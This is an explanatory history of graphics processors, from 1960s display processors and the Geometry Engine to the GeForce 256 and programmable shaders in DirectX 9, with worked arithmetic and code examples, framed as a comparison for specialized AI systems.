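# How graphics processors became general-purpose parallel computers, and what that suggests about specialized AI systems

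## What graphics hardware does, and how it worked before it was programmable, 1968–2000

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip built to compute images. GPUs now also run scientific simulations and train large neural networks, but the first ones could only draw. Between 1999 and 2012, GPU makers let programmers run their own code on the chips, scientists used them for calculations unrelated to images, the chip company Nvidia released a general programming system for them, and AI researchers adopted them as their main hardware. GPUs are a fairly well documented case of a specialized tool becoming a general one, which makes them a natural comparison for specialized AI systems, meaning models or products trained or sold for one kind of task. Those systems may or may not become general in a similar way. How far the comparison holds depends on what the chips could do at each stage, beginning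 with drawing triangles.

### One triangle, from scene to screen

Most 3D programs represent a scene as a mesh of triangles. Each corner of a triangle is a vertex, which has a position in space and usually a color. The hardware turns the mesh into a picture in a fixed sequence of steps called the graphics pipeline. It calculates where each vertex appears on the screen, fills the triangles with candidate pixels, colors those pixels, and writes the result to memory.

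Take a triangle 2 units in front of the viewer, with vertices at (1, 0.5, 2), (−1, 0.5, 2) and (0, −1, 2). The three numbers are the distances to the right, upward and away from the viewer. The screen measures 1024 by 1024 pixels. The arithmetic below follows Clark (1982), in *The Geometry Engine*, a paper on an early chip for exactly this job. The hardware appends a 1 to each position and multiplies the resulting row of four numbers by a 4×4 matrix M:

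[x′ y′ z′ w′] = [x y z 1] M

Suppose the viewer can see things between a nearest distance N = 1 and a farthest distance F = 3. Clark's formulas for perspective are a = (1 + N/F)/(1 − N/F) and b = −2N/(1 − N/F), which here come to a = 2 and b = −3. They go into the third column of the matrix:

```
1   0   0   0
0   1   0   0
0   0   2   1
0   0  −3   0
```

For the first vertex, the product is [1, 0.5, 2×2 − 3, 2], or [1, 0.5, 1, 2]. The fourth number, w′, is now a copy of the distance from the viewer. The hardware first clips the triangle, which means cutting off any part where x′, y′ or z′ is outside the range −w′ to w′, because that part is out of view. Here 1, 0.5 and 1 all lie between −2 and 2, so the vertex stays. The hardware then divides by w′, which gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, and scales the first two values to the size of the screen, giving X = 0.5 × 512 + 512 = 768 and Y = 0.25 × 512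 + 512 = 640. If the same vertex were 2.5 units away, X would be about 717, closer to the middle of the screen. The division therefore makes distant objects look smaller. The third value, 0.5, measures depth on a scale from −1 at the nearest distance to 1 at the farthest, and the hardware keeps it for later.

The matrix is useful because rotations, shifts, changes of size and perspective all fit the same 4×4 form, and multiplying several such matrices together gives a single 4×4 matrix. A circuit that can multiply a vertex by a 4×4 matrix, which takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions, can therefore place any object anywhere, seen from any side. At the same stage, the pipeline usually uses the angle between the surface and the direction of the light to calculate how brightly a lamp lights each vertex.

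The other two vertices land at (256, 640) and (512, 256), and the hardware must now find the pixels inside the triangle. One method gives each edge an expression of the form Ax + By + C, which is positive on the inner side of the edge and negative on the outer side. For this triangle the three expressions are 640 − y, y − 1.5x + 512 and y + 1.5x − 1024. At the pixel (512, 500) they equal 140, 244 and 244, all positive, so the pixel lies inside. At (300, 300) the last expression equals −274, so that pixel lies outside. About 98,000 pixels lie inside, and each yields a fragment, a candidate pixel with its own depth and color.

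A fragment is only a candidate for its pixel because something else may be in front of it. The hardware blends the colors of the triangle's three vertices according to the fragment's position, and often looks up another color in a stored picture called a texture, such as a pattern of bricks. It then compares the fragment's depth with the depth stored for that pixel in a table called the Z-buffer. If the earlier fragment is nearer to the viewer, the hardware discards the new one. Otherwise, it writes the new fragment's color to the frame buffer, the memory that holds the finished image, and replaces the old depth with the new one.

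### Parallel work, and how a CPU differs

Three vertices have turned into some 98,000 fragments, and none of them depends on the result of any other. The hardware can compute the pixel at (512, 500) before its neighbor, after it or at the same moment. The vertices are also independent of one another. Order does matter in some cases. Two fragments that fall on the same pixel have to go through the depth comparison one at a time, and see-through surfaces come out wrong unless the hardware blends them in order. But for most of the work, an engineer can get more speed by adding more copies of the same circuit. ACM SIGGRAPH's *The Eras of GPU Development* (2025) reports that the number of triangles drawn per second grew nearly 2.5 times a year before 1999, faster than transistor counts, and attributes the difference to this parallelism.

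Drawing fragments requires heavy memory traffic. A fragment that passes the depth test reads one depth, writes one depth and one color, and may read four neighboring texture values to get a smooth result. At 4 bytes per value, that is 28 bytes with the texture reads included. For the single triangle above, redrawn 60 times a second, it comes to about 165 million bytes a second, before any savings from neighboring fragments that share texture values. A real scene has many thousands of triangles, and often several of them cover the same pixel.

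The response time for a single fragment, however, hardly matters. A screen that shows 60 images a second allows 16.7 milliseconds for each. As long as the whole image is ready in time, the viewer can't tell whether one fragment took a hundred nanoseconds or ten microseconds to pass through the pipeline.

The central processing unit (CPU), a computer's main processor, runs programs that are largely chains of instructions in which one step needs the result of the step before, so a single slow trip to memory can hold up everything behind it. CPU designers therefore give much of the chip to caches (small, fast memories that hold recently used data) and to circuits that predict which instruction will come next. GPU designers can use that area for arithmetic. *Evolution of the Graphical Processing Unit* (Crow, 2004), a master's paper at the University of Nevada, Reno, identified data reuse as the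 main difference. Graphics is highly parallel, requires a lot of arithmetic and rarely uses the same number twice, so the GPUs of the time had only small, low-bandwidth caches. Many other calculations are just as parallel and require just as much arithmetic, but they use the same numbers repeatedly and so benefited from a CPU's large caches.

### Speed, memory traffic and two senses of "general"

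Engineers measure arithmetic speed in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Advertisements and most comparisons use peak FLOPS, the rate a chip would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy on every clock cycle. *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*, a 2021 history by Dally, Keckler and Kirk, gives 108 billion FLOPS for Nvidia's GeForce 6 and 8 billion for a CPU of the same period. (Dally and Keckler work at Nvidia and Kirk was its chief scientist, so this is an insiders' account, though a detailed one.) A program may get far less than the peak. When Crow multiplied matrices on a GPU and on a CPU in 2004, the CPU did better, and he named limited cache bandwidth as one obstacle to using GPUs outside graphics.

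Arithmetic intensity explains such results. It is the number of arithmetic operations a calculation does for each number it moves to or from memory. The standard example is matrix multiplication, which matters a great deal for neural networks. The product of two n×n matrices has n² entries, and each entry is a sum of n products, so the calculation takes n³ multiply–adds (a multiplication followed by an addition). The hardware has to read two matrices and write one, which moves 3n² numbers. That is n/3 multiply–adds for every number moved, or 1,000 when n = 3,000.

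| Calculation | Numbers moved | Arithmetic | Operations per number moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two lists of n numbers | 3n | n additions | 1/3 |
| Multiply an n×n matrix by a list of n numbers | about n² | n² multiply–adds | about 1 |
| Transform one vertex, with the matrix already on the chip | 8 | 16 multiply–adds | 2 |
| Multiply two n×n matrices | 3n² | n³ multiply–adds | n/3 |

Suppose a chip can do 100 billion multiply–adds a second but can move only 10 billion numbers a second. It needs to do at least 10 operations per number moved to stay busy. Adding two long lists moves three numbers per addition, two in and one out, so the chip would do about 3.3 billion additions a second, or about 3 percent of its peak, and more arithmetic units would not help.

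The value n/3 is a maximum that assumes the chip fetches each number once and keeps it until it has been used in all n of its products. A chip that could store nothing would fetch two new numbers for each multiply–add, and the ratio would drop to 1/2 however large the matrices were. Real programs work on square blocks. Each pair of b×b blocks contains 2b² numbers to read and supports b³ multiply–adds, or b/2 per number. The bigger the block that fits on the chip, the closer the program gets to the maximum, so small caches could eliminate a GPU's advantage on a task that seems ideal for it in theory.

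A device can be "general" in its range, meaning what it can compute at all, or in its efficiency, meaning what it computes better than the alternatives in time, money or energy. A CPU has practically unlimited range, since it can run any program given enough time and memory, but it draws triangles inefficiently. A circuit that only fills triangles does so very well but has almost no range. A chip can gain range without becoming the best choice for any new task, and then hardly anyone has a reason to use the added range.

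### Display processors and the wheel of reincarnation

Computer displays of the early 1960s needed very little hardware because the main computer did the drawing. On the Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-1, the program painted one point at a time by specifying its x and y coordinates, according to the Computer History Museum's *Graphics* page. The glow faded quickly, so the program had to keep repainting, and the screen went dark whenever the processor did anything else.

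Engineers improved on this a step at a time. They added a circuit that read a list of points from memory and drew them repeatedly on its own. Programmers wanted to change part of a picture without copying the whole list, so engineers added an instruction to jump to another list. The letter A might appear in twenty places, so they added something like a subroutine, a list the circuit could run at different positions before returning to where it had been. Straight lines took many simple sums, so they added arithmetic and conditional instructions. The display circuit was now a computer with its own calculations to do, and engineers were tempted to attach a simple circuit to take over the repainting.

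T. H. Myer and Ivan Sutherland described this loop in 1968 and called it the "wheel of reincarnation". Their own display processor had grown, feature by feature, into something close to a full computer, and they had then felt compelled to add a subsidiary processor, which also began to grow. Each full cycle, they argued, brings the designer back to the simple original design plus one more general-purpose computer. Each step is reasonable on its own because it takes work off a busier machine at a modest price. They broke the cycle by asking where general computing power would be most useful, and they preferred to have it serve the whole system rather than sit behind the display. The answer depended heavily on how far the display was from its parent computer. Bell Labs had a reason to choose differently for its GRAPHIC-2 console. The *Graphic 2 Overview* explains that a small general-purpose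 computer next to the display processor allowed the console to sit far from the central machine, connected by an ordinary voice-grade line.

The wheel is an observation drawn from a few machines, and we can't use it to predict how long a turn takes or whether a given design will complete one. But the pressure it describes applied to graphics hardware for decades afterward, because designers could always add another useful feature that would make the helper processor more general.

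Sutherland was developing new special-purpose circuits in the same year. *Hardware for a Three-Dimensional Display* (Sutherland, 1968), a final report from Harvard to the United States government, includes circuit drawings for a matrix multiplier and a "clipping divider", built for a head-worn display. These two circuits performed most of the vertex processing described in the example above, but they produced only line drawings. Solid objects, where near surfaces hide far ones, were much harder. Sutherland (1968) told a conference that the only real-time solution was a very expensive special-purpose computer at NASA in Houston, which could show only relatively simple objects. He thought only two of the software methods of the day might eventually handle reasonably complex scenes in real time. The time the others needed appeared to grow with the square of the scene's complexity.

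Also in 1968, David Evans and Sutherland founded the Evans & Sutherland Computer Corporation in Salt Lake City as an offshoot of the University of Utah. The *Computer Graphics/Imaging Display Hardware History* dates the company's first line-drawing system, the LDS-1, to 1969 and its frame buffer to 1974. These machines filled several racks and were expensive, and buyers used them for demanding jobs such as flight simulators. *The Architecture of the Picture System*, which Callan wrote for the company, describes a later product that could turn, move and resize three-dimensional line figures smoothly in true perspective while the user watched.

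In *A General Purpose, Expandable Processor for Real-Time Computer Graphics*, Eastman and Wooten (1974) found that the CPUs then on sale were unsuited to real-time graphics on a television-type screen. As a compromise between an ordinary computer and special-purpose hardware, they proposed a general processor with room in its instruction set for graphics algorithms built as special hardware.

### The Geometry Engine and Pixel-Planes 5

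In *A VLSI-Oriented Architecture for Real-Time Raster Display of Shaded Polygons*, Fussell and Rathi (1982) estimated that the best systems for displaying shaded images in real time could handle between 1,000 and 4,000 polygons. They thought that handling 25,000 at a reasonable cost would require putting large parts of the machine on custom chips.

At Stanford University, James Clark had just designed such a chip for the vertex half of the pipeline, with money from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. He called it the Geometry Engine. A full system used twelve identical chips in a row. The first four multiplied vertices by the 4×4 matrix, the next six each clipped against one boundary of the visible region, and the last two did the perspective division and the scaling to the screen. Each chip's configuration register, loaded at power-on, determined which of the twelve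 jobs it did. A customer who did not need clipping at the near and far limits could save money by leaving out two chips.

The twelve chips together did the equivalent of 5 million floating-point operations a second and finished one point every 15 microseconds. That is 75 operations per point and, at 30 images a second, a little over 2,000 points per image. The system had no unit for fetching instructions, so it could not run a program of its own. A separate processor, a Motorola 68000, had to send it every command and number.

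Clark nevertheless found a use for it beyond drawing. When a user pointed at something on the screen, the program had to find out which object was there. It loaded a matrix that shrank the visible region to a tiny window around the cursor, switched off the output of coordinates and sent the whole scene through. If a drawing command still came out, some part of its object was inside the window. The chips clipped the scene as usual, but the program used the result to identify the object. Twenty years later, scientists would use graphics chips for much more by reinterpreting their output in the same way.

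Clark brought the chip to market with his company Silicon Graphics, which built a new generation of professional 3D workstations in the late 1980s. Nvidia's founders later took those machines as their model. Clark expected the twelve chips to shrink to a single chip of half a million transistors within about five years.

Memory speed limited the fragment half of the pipeline. Fuchs, Poulton and colleagues (1989) observed in *A Heterogeneous Multiprocessor Graphics System Using Processor-Enhanced Memories* that all fast designs had to deal with the limited rate at which hardware could read and write the frame buffer. Their group at the University of North Carolina put a tiny processor next to each pixel's memory, so that the pixel data hardly had to move. A tree of small multiply-and-add units computed Ax + By + C for all pixels at once, and the pixel processors carried out the same broadcast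 instruction, each on its own value. Processors whose pixels lay outside the triangle skipped the instruction. The group's 1986 prototype, Pixel-planes 4, used this design for a screen of 512 by 512 pixels and drew 39,000 polygons a second.

It was also large and expensive, and most of its processors were idle whenever a triangle was small. The design for Pixel-Planes 5 divided the screen into patches of 128 by 128 pixels and used up to 16 processor arrays of that size, each of which moved on to the next free patch when it finished one. A complete machine would have more than 260,000 pixel processors, up to 32 floating-point processors for the vertices, and a ring network connecting everything. The goal was a million shaded triangles a second, but the machine was still under construction when Fuchs and colleagues wrote.

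The designers wanted a general system that could handle curved surfaces, medical scans and graphics tasks they had "not yet considered". Users could program the floating-point processors in C, an ordinary programming language, and could use the pixel arrays for calculations unrelated to the screen. The 1989 design was therefore a fairly general parallel computer, a decade before anybody marketed a "GPU". It could handle a much wider range of tasks than any PC graphics card of the following ten years. It remained a research platform, and the paper points to one reason. Rival projects at IBM and Schlumberger had each built a single drawing algorithm into hardware. Users could not program those machines, and new algorithms would be hard to fit onto them, but they promised about the same million triangles a second with remarkably little hardware.

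### Why fixed hardware won at first

Buyers of personal computers faced the same trade-off at a much lower price. In 1986 Texas Instruments introduced the TMS34010, which Peddie (2019), in *Famous Graphics Chips*, calls the first programmable graphics processor chip. It was a complete microprocessor with additional instructions and circuits for graphics, and the computer magazine BYTE (1988) said its full programmability set it apart from other graphics chips. The company had already worked on the memory problem. In 1984 it introduced video RAM, a memory chip with a second port that sent data to the screen without interfering with the processor.

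IBM's 8514/A card followed in 1987. It could draw lines, fill areas and copy blocks of pixels. A program could choose among these operations and set their parameters, but it could not add new operations. Hardware that a programmer can configure but not program is called fixed-function hardware. The IBM card was roughly as fast as its programmable competitors and cost considerably less.

A hardwired circuit avoids the overhead of running a program. For each pixel in a row, a processor has to fetch and decode separate instructions to work out the color, store it, move to the next address, test whether the row is finished and jump back to the start of the loop. The circuit does all of this in one clock cycle, without fetching instructions or needing memory to hold them. When a chip has only about a hundred thousand transistors, making it programmable uses up transistors that could be used for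 drawing. But a hardwired circuit can't carry out methods its designers did not foresee. Around 1990 this mattered little to PC users, since nearly all of them wanted the same few operations.

Fixed-function hardware stayed attractive as long as programs all drew pictures with the same formulas. 3D games of the 1990s mostly did, using triangles, textures, a Z-buffer and a simple lighting rule. The software interfaces OpenGL and Microsoft's Direct3D specified the same sequence of steps as the hardware and let programmers adjust it through settings, which gave chip makers a stable target to build for.

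### PC cards and the GeForce 256

3D game consoles such as the Sony PlayStation created a mass market for 3D graphics, and companies rushed to bring it to the PC. Dally and colleagues count more than 60 firms founded to do this. Peddie, in *Famous graphics chips*, reports that the number of companies offering or designing PC graphics chips peaked at 47 in 1998. Jensen Huang, Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem founded Nvidia in 1993 because they expected ever larger chips to make the workstation pipeline affordable for people who played games.

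The first 3D cards for the PC took over only the fragment work. The CPU transformed, clipped and lit the vertices, then sent triangles in screen coordinates to the card, which filled, textured and depth-tested them. Nvidia's first success, the RIVA 128 of 1997, worked this way. Its successors, the TNT and TNT2, applied several textures at once and processed several pixels in parallel. Leaving the vertices to the CPU made sense because a triangle has three vertices but may have thousands of fragments. But it also meant the CPU limited how many triangles a game could show.

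The GeForce 256, which Nvidia released in 1999, put geometry processing and rendering on one chip. Nvidia advertised it as the world's first GPU and defined the term to fit, as a single-chip processor that transforms, lights, clips and renders. *Famous Graphics Chips* (Peddie, 2021) notes that the term had been in use since at least the 1980s. Silicon Graphics workstations had also long performed these functions across several chips, but the GeForce 256 was new in combining them on one, at a price that players would pay. The chip is usually said to have 17 million transistors, though Tom's Hardware's *Full Review NVIDIA's new GeForce256 'GPU'* gave 23 million at launch. The review compared that count to those of the latest AMD and Intel CPUs, and remarked that those companies charged more than ten times as much for their chips. On either figure, a chip made for games had reached or come close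 to the complexity of a main processor.

Once the CPU no longer had to process vertices, games could use far more detailed shapes. ACM SIGGRAPH estimates that by 2001 PC graphics had become good enough to make expensive special-purpose systems unnecessary. Silicon Graphics later went bankrupt, and another company bought what was left of it in 2009, according to the IEEE Computer Society.

The GeForce 256 helped establish the product line and the market that paid for later chips, so it is defensible in business terms for Singh (2024), in *Game-Changer*, an anniversary article for Nvidia, to credit it with laying the foundation for today's generative AI. The claim is misleading as a description of the chip, whose vertex and pixel circuits Dally and colleagues call "configurable fixed-function hardware", arranged in a hardwired pipeline. The chip did vastly more arithmetic than the Geometry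 Engine had done 17 years earlier, but its range of operations was hardly wider, and was well short of what the designers of Pixel-Planes 5 had planned in 1989. Microsoft's DirectX 7, an interface released in September 1999 with support for this kind of chip, gave game developers many settings for matrices, lights, fog and combinations of textures. Developers who wanted water, skin or cartoon outlines that these settings could not produce had no way to write their own formulas and run them on the chip. Small programs called shaders were introduced to let them do so.

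## Programmable shaders, 1998–2005

Film studios ran into the limits of fixed lighting formulas well before game developers did. At Lucasfilm, Robert Cook (1984) objected in *Shade Trees* that shading software made every surface fit one fixed model. He described each surface with its own tree of simple operations, which could also save time because a plain surface needed only a small tree. A year later, Ken Perlin extended the idea to a full language with loops and conditions. These programmers used "shader" to mean a short program that calculates the color of a point on a surface and is written by a user of the drawing system rather than its designer.

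### RenderMan's shading language

The best-known language for such programs belonged to RenderMan, the rendering system of the animation company Pixar. *A Language for Shading and Lighting Calculations* (Hanrahan and Lawson, 1990) explained why its designers chose a language over a better fixed formula. Almost every system in use had a slightly different formula, and researchers kept publishing new ones. Some materials had no neat formula at all. Varnished wood, for example, is easier to describe as a procedure (compute the wood, then apply the varnish) than as an equation. A single formula with enough settings to cover everything would also waste computation on simple surfaces, because it would include steps that only complicated ones need.

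These arguments apply more strongly to fixed-function cards, which nobody could modify between films. In the student survey *History and Evolution of GPU Architecture*, McClanahan (2010) calls inflexibility the main problem with the cards of 1999, which could not use features added in later versions of OpenGL and DirectX.

RenderMan's language was a small relative of C with built-in types for colors and points. The formula for a matte surface took one line:

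```
C * max(0, L.N)
```

C is the color of the surface, N is the direction perpendicular to it (the normal), and L is the direction to the lamp. Both directions are vectors of three numbers, scaled to length 1. The dot product L.N multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which gives the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A surface that faces the lamp directly gets 1, one tilted by 60 degrees gets 0.5, and one that faces away gets a negative number, which max replaces with 0.

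A RenderMan surface shader handled one tiny piece of surface and the light arriving there. It did not depend on how the rest of the system had computed that light, so shadows and reflections from other objects were handled outside it. Hanrahan and Lawson wanted this separation so that the same shader would work with many rendering methods, in hardware or software. It also suits parallel machines well, because a program that doesn't depend on neighboring points can run on any number of points at once.

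The language also divided variables into uniform ones, which have the same value across a surface, and varying ones, which change from point to point. When a calculation depended only on uniform variables, the compiler could do it once and reuse the result.

### Shading in real time

A film frame could take anywhere from minutes to a day to draw. *A Shading Language on Graphics Hardware* (Olano and Lastra, 1998) reported the first system that ran a shading language in real time, at 30 images a second. The system ran on a machine called PixelFlow, and its language looked much like RenderMan's. Pixel-Planes 5, an earlier machine from the same university group, had run simple shaders written in an assembly-like language.

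One example shader draws a brick wall on a single flat polygon. For each pixel, it divides the pixel's height on the wall by the height of a brick to find the row. It shifts every second row by half a brick, then works out where the pixel lies within its own brick. If the pixel is within a mortar's width of the brick's edge, it gets the mortar color; otherwise it gets the brick color. A few more lines add grain, dented mortar and small differences between bricks. A stored photograph of a wall could look as good, but changing the width of its bricks would require a new photograph.

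PixelFlow kept the Pixel-Planes design of one small processor per pixel, all following the same instruction, and colored the screen in blocks of 128 by 64 pixels. A 1280 by 1024 screen has 160 blocks, so each of a machine's four shading units had to color 40 blocks in 33 milliseconds, or one every 825 microseconds. The brick shader took 613 microseconds per block. The shader for a mirror with moving ripples took 1,058 microseconds, which was too long if the mirror appeared in every block, but a machine with sixteen units would have had 3,300 microseconds per block.

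Getting even this far took some ingenuity, and most of the difficulties came back in later GPUs:

- The pixel processors had no floating-point circuits. Adding two 16-bit fixed-point numbers (whole numbers with an agreed position for the decimal point) took 0.07 microseconds for a whole block, and adding two 32-bit floating-point numbers took 3.08, about 44 times as long.
- When a shader contained an "if", some pixels might need one branch and some the other. The array ran both, switching off the processors that did not need the current one, so the block spent time on both.
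- Each pixel had only 256 bytes of memory. The brick shader left 46 of them free, and one shader for scientific data left a single byte. The compiler had to reuse the same bytes for different variables as the program went along.
- An ordinary microprocessor computed the uniform values once and sent them to the array, which saved both time and pixel memory.

PixelFlow implemented the standard OpenGL lighting formula as one shader among others and used it by default, so programs written without shaders still worked. But each unit of the machine contained two workstation processors as well as its pixel array, so putting several units in a games PC was impractical.

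A compiler could also run shaders on ordinary graphics hardware by splitting them into many drawing passes. One pass might multiply two colors and store the result in the frame buffer, and the next might read it back and add a third. This made a wider range of shaders possible but increased memory traffic, because every intermediate result had to be written to memory and read back. Two additions to the hardware would have been enough to support a general shading language this way: numbers with more range and precision than an ordinary color, and the ability to use a computed value as a texture lookup address.

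In 2001, a Stanford University group that included Hanrahan published a real-time shading language that made better use of the new chips. It refined RenderMan's two kinds of variable into four rates of calculation: once and for all, once per group of triangles, once per vertex, and once per fragment. The programmer wrote one shader, and the compiler sent each part of it to the CPU, the vertex hardware or the fragment hardware. For the large triangle in the previous section, moving an operation from the fragments to the vertices makes it run about 33,000 times less often. This works only if blending the three vertex results across the triangle gives the right answer, which it often doesn't for lighting.

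### The vertex engine of the GeForce 3

Nvidia began selling game players programmable hardware with the GeForce 3, which *The Evolution of Shaders* (Peddie, 2025) dates to February 2001. The chip had 57 million transistors, more than twice the higher figure for the GeForce 256. Nvidia engineers Erik Lindholm, Mark Kilgard and Henry Moreton published the design of the chip's vertex engine the same year.

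The engine ran a small program once for every vertex. It offered 17 operations, mostly additions, multiplications, dot products and comparisons, and each worked on registers (storage slots inside the processor) that held four floating-point numbers. A program could have up to 128 instructions, with 12 registers for intermediate results and at least 96 for constants, according to Wikipedia's *Shader model*. The 4×4 matrix multiplication that had justified a custom chip in 1982 now took four instructions, each a dot product of four numbers, which left 124 for other work. A program could move each vertex up and down with a wave formula to make water, or blend the positions given by several matrices so that a character's skin bent smoothly at the elbow. A full matrix fills four registers, so 96 constant registers hold at most 24 matrices, and a game might have to split up a figure with more joints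 and draw it in pieces.

The vertex program took in one vertex and put out one vertex. It could not create a vertex, read another one or keep data for the next. It could not jump, so it always ran every instruction in order. To choose between two results, a and b, a developer had to calculate both. A comparison instruction set a number s to 1 or 0, and the program computed s × a + (1 − s) × b, which equals a or b. Because of these restrictions, every vertex took the same number of steps, and the hardware could easily process several vertices at once without checking whether they affected each other.

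Nvidia soon removed the ban on jumps. Its next specification for vertex programs, *NV vertex program2*, added unconditional and conditional branches and up to four levels of subroutine calls.

### Which chip had the first programmable fragment shaders?

Programming the fragment stage was harder to do cheaply, because fragments vastly outnumber vertices. By Peddie's count the GeForce 3 had four pixel shader units and one vertex shader unit, so anything added to the pixel unit cost four times the area. ("Pixel shader" is Microsoft's name for a fragment shader.)

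Accounts differ on whether those four units were programmable. McClanahan limits the GeForce 3's programmability to the vertex stage and calls two 2002 cards, Nvidia's GeForce FX and its rival ATI's Radeon 9700, the first fully programmable ones. Peddie dates programmable shaders in general to the GeForce 3.

The DirectX documentation supports Peddie's account. According to the tutorial *Introduction to Shader Programming Part III*, Direct3D colored pixels with a fixed chain of texture operations until version 8.0 introduced pixel shaders. Pixel shader version 1.1, the earliest in Microsoft's reference table, allowed at most four texture instructions and eight arithmetic ones. The card maker EVGA sold the GeForce 3 as a DirectX 8 chip with programmable vertex and pixel shaders. Developers could therefore run their own fragment programs on a GeForce 3 in 2001, but only very short ones.

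McClanahan's version has some merit, though. In version 1.1, all the texture instructions had to come before the arithmetic, much as in the old fixed chain. Microsoft's *ps_1_1, ps_1_2, ps_1_3, ps_1_4 Instructions* includes an instruction just for one graphics trick, a "fake bump environment-map transform". A fragment unit with twelve steps, a fixed order and built-in tricks is somewhere between a configurable circuit and a processor. The larger change came with DirectX 9 and floating-point fragment shaders, which appeared first in the Radeon 9700 in the summer of 2002. Nvidia announced the GeForce FX late that year, but it didn't reach buyers until 2003.

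The table combines Microsoft's limits for fragment programs with vertex limits from Wikipedia. The chips are examples of each generation, and some exceeded the minimum.

| Interface and shader version | Example | Longest vertex program | Longest fragment program | Numbers in fragment programs | Branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectX 7 | GeForce 256, 1999 | settings only | settings only | fixed point | none |
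| DirectX 8, version 1.1 | GeForce 3, 2001 | 128 instructions | 4 texture + 8 arithmetic | fixed point, −1 to 1 guaranteed | none |
| DirectX 8.1, version 1.4 | Radeon 8500, 2001 | 128 | two phases, each 6 texture + 8 arithmetic | fixed point, wider range | none |
| DirectX 9, version 2.0 | Radeon 9700, 2002 | 256 | 32 texture + 64 arithmetic | floating point, 24 bits | vertex programs only, on conditions set before drawing |
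| DirectX 9, version 3.0 | GeForce 6, 2004 | at least 512 | at least 512 | floating point, 32 bits | both kinds of program, on computed values |

In three years, the longest fragment program that a developer could count on grew from 12 instructions to 512. A program with loops could execute more instructions than it contained, because a loop runs the same instructions repeatedly. Version 2.0 did not allow loops in fragment programs, according to Microsoft's *Flow Control Limitations*. For version 3.0, Microsoft also lists 32 registers for intermediate results and no limit on texture instructions, or on chains of lookups in which one texture supplies the address for the next.

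### One shader, line by line

The matte surface formula from RenderMan makes a good test of what each generation could do. Here it is as a DirectX 9 fragment shader, with the surface color taken from a texture of bricks:

```
sampler2D bricks;

float4 main(float3 N : TEXCOORD0,
            float3 L : TEXCOORD1,
            float2 uv : TEXCOORD2) : COLOR
{
    float3 n = normalize(N);         // 1
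    float3 l = normalize(L);         // 2
    float  d = max(0, dot(n, l));    // 3
    float4 c = tex2D(bricks, uv);    // 4
    return d * c;                    // 5
}
```

For each corner of the triangle, the vertex program supplies a normal N, a vector L from the vertex to the lamp, and a texture position uv. Fixed circuits blend the three sets of values across the triangle, and the shader runs once per fragment with the blended values. The label TEXCOORD is left over from the fixed pipeline, whose slots were built to carry texture positions. The programmer here uses two of them for the directions N and L.

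Suppose an 8-unit edge of a triangle lies along a flat floor, and a lamp hangs 3 units above its midpoint. The vector to the lamp is 4 units along and 3 up from one end, and −4 along and 3 up from the other. The normal points straight up everywhere.

At the midpoint, the blended L is 0 along and 3 up. Line 1 leaves the normal as it is. Line 2 divides L by its length, 3, to give 0 along and 1 up. The dot product in line 3 is 1, so the floor directly under the lamp has full brightness. Line 4 looks up the texture, which gives, say, 0.8 red, 0.4 green and 0.2 blue, and line 5 multiplies those by 1. Halfway from the midpoint to one end, the blended L is 2 along and 3 up, with a length of about 3.61, so line 3 gives 3/3.61, or 0.83. At the ends, the length is 5 and the brightness is 3/5, or 0.6.

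The fixed pipeline of the GeForce 256 used the same formula but applied it only at the vertices. It would compute 0.6 at both ends of the edge and blend the two values, giving 0.6 all along the edge and losing the bright spot under the lamp.

| Position on the edge | Fixed pipeline, lit at vertices | Fragment shader |
|---|---|---|
| Either end | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Halfway to the midpoint | 0.6 | 0.83 |
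| Midpoint, under the lamp | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Developers could work around this by cutting the floor into many small triangles, so that some vertices lay close to the bright spot, or by storing the lighting in a texture beforehand, which worked as long as neither the lamp nor the floor moved. Chip designers could also build this particular formula into a fixed circuit, and to some extent they did, since some cards before the GeForce 3 had a setting for a dot product at each pixel. But the next formula would have needed another setting and probably another chip. With a program, a developer who wants the flat bands of a cartoon adds `d = floor(4 * d) / 4` after line 3.

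The shader fits well within the limits of a version 2.0 chip. Each normalize takes three instructions: a dot product of the vector with itself, a reciprocal square root and a multiplication. The whole shader, including one instruction to output the result, uses ten of the 64 arithmetic instructions allowed and one of the 32 texture instructions.

The same code would not run on a GeForce 3, which had no square root instruction for fragments and allowed only eight arithmetic steps. Programmers replaced the division with lookups in a texture, using memory meant for pictures as a table of mathematical results. They filled the texture in advance with vectors of length 1, so that a lookup in any direction returned the one pointing that way. Two of these lookups and one for the bricks used three of the four texture instructions, and the only arithmetic left was a dot product and a multiplication.

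This workaround was good enough for matte surfaces but much worse for shiny ones, where a common formula raises a cosine to a high power to get a small, sharp highlight. If the chip stores numbers between 0 and 1 in 255 steps, the largest value below 1 is 254/255. Raised to the 32nd power, that is about 0.88, so neighboring pixels at the center of the highlight jump from a brightness of 255 to 225, and the viewer sees rings. Floating-point fragment shaders removed this defect. Graphics programmers had requested them for better highlights and more accurate lighting, not for scientific computing.

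### Cg, HLSL and GLSL

Programmers wrote the first shaders in assembly language, one hardware instruction per line. That was manageable for twelve instructions but not for several hundred. Nvidia introduced Cg ("C for graphics") in 2002, and Microsoft included its High-Level Shading Language (HLSL) in DirectX 9. The two companies had developed these languages together, and they are nearly identical. The OpenGL Shading Language, GLSL, became part of OpenGL 2.0 in 2004. All three look like C with added types for short vectors and matrices, and a RenderMan programmer from 1990 would have found them mostly familiar.

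A compiler turned HLSL into the standard instructions for one of the versions in the table. The driver, software supplied by the chip maker with the card, then translated those into the chip's own instructions. With GLSL, the driver did all the translation. In both cases, games did not depend on the chip's own instruction set, so chip makers could replace it in every generation without breaking old games. CPU makers could not do this because their customers expected existing programs to run unchanged on new processors.

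These languages also have no commands for parallel work. The programmer writes a function for one vertex or one fragment, and the chip determines how many run at once. Peddie reports that Nvidia sold 26 versions of its GeForce 7 from August 2005 to July 2007, with 2 to 24 pixel shader units. The same shader could run on all of them and would finish sooner on those with more units. Many researchers had tried to get ordinary programmers to write parallel programs. Game developers now did so daily, mostly without having to think about it, because the pipeline had already divided the work into independent pieces.

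Shaders were only partly portable. One with 100 arithmetic instructions exceeded the limit in version 2.0, so a game often shipped with several versions of an effect for different cards. Branching could also slow a shader down, because a chip that, like PixelFlow, runs one instruction on many fragments at once has to execute both sides of an "if" when the fragments take different branches.

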